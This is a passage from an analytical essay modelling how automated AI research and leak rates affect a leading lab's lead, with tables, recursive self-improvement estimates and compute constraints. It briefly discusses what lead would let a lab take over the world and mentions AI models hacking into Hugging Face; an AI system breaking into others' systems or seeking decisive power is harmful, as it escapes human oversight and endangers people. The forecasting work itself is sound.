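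Over two years, the lead depends on both leaks and whether the rival automates. When both labs automate, stopping leaks adds 1.96 to the lead. If leaks continue but the rival doesn't automate, the lead is 2.42 larger than if both did. If the rival doesn't automate and nothing leaks, the lead reaches 8.90, more than the two separate gains would suggest. But a rival is unlikely to keep working at its old pace for two years while the leader works five times as fast, given how many labs are already automating.

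### The same lead in months

If both labs speed up and λ stays at 1, the gap eventually settles at 1.5, five times its old size. The rival then advances as fast as the leader, at a pace of 5, through its own research and the leaks combined. It therefore reaches the leader's present position in 1.5/5 = 0.3 years, the same as before automation.

The lead in time is shorter before the gap settles. The next table gives the lead in months if both labs speed up and keep their new pace. Before automation, the lead was 3.6 months in every row.

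| Leak rate λ | Just after the speed-up | After half a year | After two years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 11.3 | Keeps growing |

The lead falls to about a month immediately, whether or not discoveries leak, because the rival now works five times as fast while the leader has the same secrets as the day before. This is the mistake Kokotajlo found. If labs automated gradually, the fall would be less sudden. Secrecy speeds up the recovery. With no leaks, the lead is back to 3.6 months after half a year, whereas with λ = 1 it only approaches that figure in the long run.

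Outsiders might not notice the fall, because they usually measure the lag differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, which people usually mean, is how long ago the leader had what the rival has now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level, and it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. Just after the speed-up in the model, the backward-looking gap would still be 3.6 months, although the rival would need only about one month to reach the leader's current level.

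### Which lead gives power

A commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". His original rule already supported the commenter's suggestion, since he had said the necessary lead would shrink from 30 years to 3 if progress became ten times as fast, and both leads represent the same amount of progress.

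The lead in ideas probably matters more when the leader's systems compete directly with a rival's. Fist and colleagues reported that AI's hacking ability doubles every five months. If it doubles with every five months' worth of progress at the old pace, a lead of 0.3 years of such progress would make the leader's model about 1.6 times as capable at hacking as the rival's, and a lead of 1.5 years would make it 12 times as capable. The lead in time is 3.6 months in both cases, but the rival would find the second model much harder to defend against.

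Time matters more when the leader wants to do something that faster research can't speed up much, such as building a data centre or getting a law passed. Kokotajlo wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, but a navy that knew how to build one still needed time to build it. If a lab's AI systems design a better chip in a week, the lab may still wait many months for a factory to make it.

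A lab might also use its lead to stop and check whether its models are safe. Suppose both labs have been working five times as fast for half a year, and the leader then pauses its research for three months. With λ = 1, the rival catches up after about ten weeks, before the pause ends. With no leaks, it needs 3.6 months, so the leader is still ahead when the pause ends. In this example, stopping leaks adds only 0.28 to the lead in ideas, but it could determine whether the leader is willing to pause.

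### Leaks that speed up too

All these results depend on the leak rate not rising as research speeds up. If λ also rose fivefold, the lead in ideas would stay at 0.3 and the lead in time would fall permanently to about three weeks.

Kokotajlo's claim that leaks would become only a bit more common could also support a more optimistic model. If the number of leaked insights stays the same while the leader discovers many more, the share that leaks falls. With leakage fixed at its old level of 0.3 a year and both labs sped up, the lead after two years would be 2.7 instead of 1.34. Fixed leakage might be realistic for leaks through people, since a departing engineer can remember only so much, however many discoveries the lab has made. It is less realistic for stolen files, which contain more when research is faster.

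A commenter on the review made the related argument that much of what makes leaking and spying possible is social, and so may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead, measured in time.

The argument fits human channels well, since an engineer still needs weeks to negotiate a job and a spy may need years to gain a colleague's trust. But automation closes these channels, and some of the others are much faster. An AI agent can publish a finding immediately, and OpenAI's models needed only hours to break into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo's claim may therefore be more plausible for today's labs than for the automated labs he was writing about.

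### Discoveries that speed up further research

In Kokotajlo's model, a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster. The gap equation leaves this out, but one more term can include it:

dG/dt = a − b + (f − λ)G.

Here f is how much each year of lead speeds up the leader's research, minus how much it slows it down because the easy discoveries are behind it. If f is negative, the rival gains ground by making easier discoveries, even if nothing leaks. This is what happens to the lead in ideas in the long run when both labs are five times as fast:

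| Net effect of a lead on research, f | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Settles at 1.0 | Settles at 1.5 | Settles at 3.0 |
| 0 | Settles at 1.5 | Settles at 3.0 | Grows steadily |
| 0.5 | Settles at 3.0 | Grows steadily | Grows ever faster |

Fewer leaks could therefore have a much larger effect than the earlier tables suggest. With f = 0.5, reducing λ from 1 to anything below 0.5 turns a lead that levels off into one that grows ever faster. But with f = −0.5, even perfect secrecy gives the leader only a limited advantage.

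*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) analyses the same balance between research speeding up and becoming harder. In its model, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next when the boost they give to research exceeds the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Leaks also work against a leader, because they give its rivals some of that boost.

The evidence so far suggests that f is negative. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or computing power only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the speedups that AI engineers report put the figure at about 9%. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain,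 and they think the effect has been getting stronger.

A positive f might also not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce temporary spurts of progress. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a lab's chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. A leader that reaches this limit cannot improve the code further, so its rivals can catch up without learning any of its secrets.

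The equation also leaves out what the leader learns from others. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three labs share little with one another, and the most advanced gradually pulls away. In another, three labs share a lot. Each puts in 20% less research effort than the labs in the first simulation, but one of them reaches his threshold for superintelligence after 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 years for the fastest lab in the first. He chose all the numbers for illustration and changed several at once, so the comparison doesn't measure how much secrecy slows progress. But a lab can increase its lead over its rivals and still progress more slowly than it would have in a more open field.

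Rivals can also do research with the models the leader sells, so b in the equation would rise whenever the leader released a better model. Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, thinks a competitor could even take the lead this way. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a competitor could use GPT-8 to train its own equivalent of GPT-9, having spent far less on research than OpenAI.

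### Chips and slow-leaking insights

The equation also assumes the fivefold speed-up, but experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If chips limit research, adding more AI researchers will not make either lab five times as fast, and the lab with more chips may stay faster even if all its insights leak. Secrecy could help a lab get more chips, because better models bring in revenue to pay for them. A temporary lead in ideas can therefore become a lasting difference between a and b.

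A lab can also have ideas it lacks the computing power to use yet. Burtsev simulates a case in which going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power. If data centres cannot grow quickly enough, the leader has to wait for more hardware, which gives its rivals time to catch up on methods unless they are short of chips too.

A rival also needs time to use a leaked insight, though the equation assumes that it benefits at once. If the delay is three months, the leader makes three months' worth of progress in the meantime at the old pace, or 15 months' worth at five times that pace. The rival would have to use its own AI researchers to shorten the delay.

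Leak rates also differ between insights. Suppose half of the leader's new insights leak at a rate of 1.8 a year and the other half at 0.2. The average rate is still 1, but with both labs sped up, the lead in ideas would settle at about 4.2 instead of 1.5, and slow-leaking insights would make up 90% of it. That lead would take many years to build up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, although others may stay valuable for years. If faster research makes old methods obsolete sooner, many of the slow-leaking insights will lose their value before they leak. The lead that remains will probably consist largely of long code and detailed designs.
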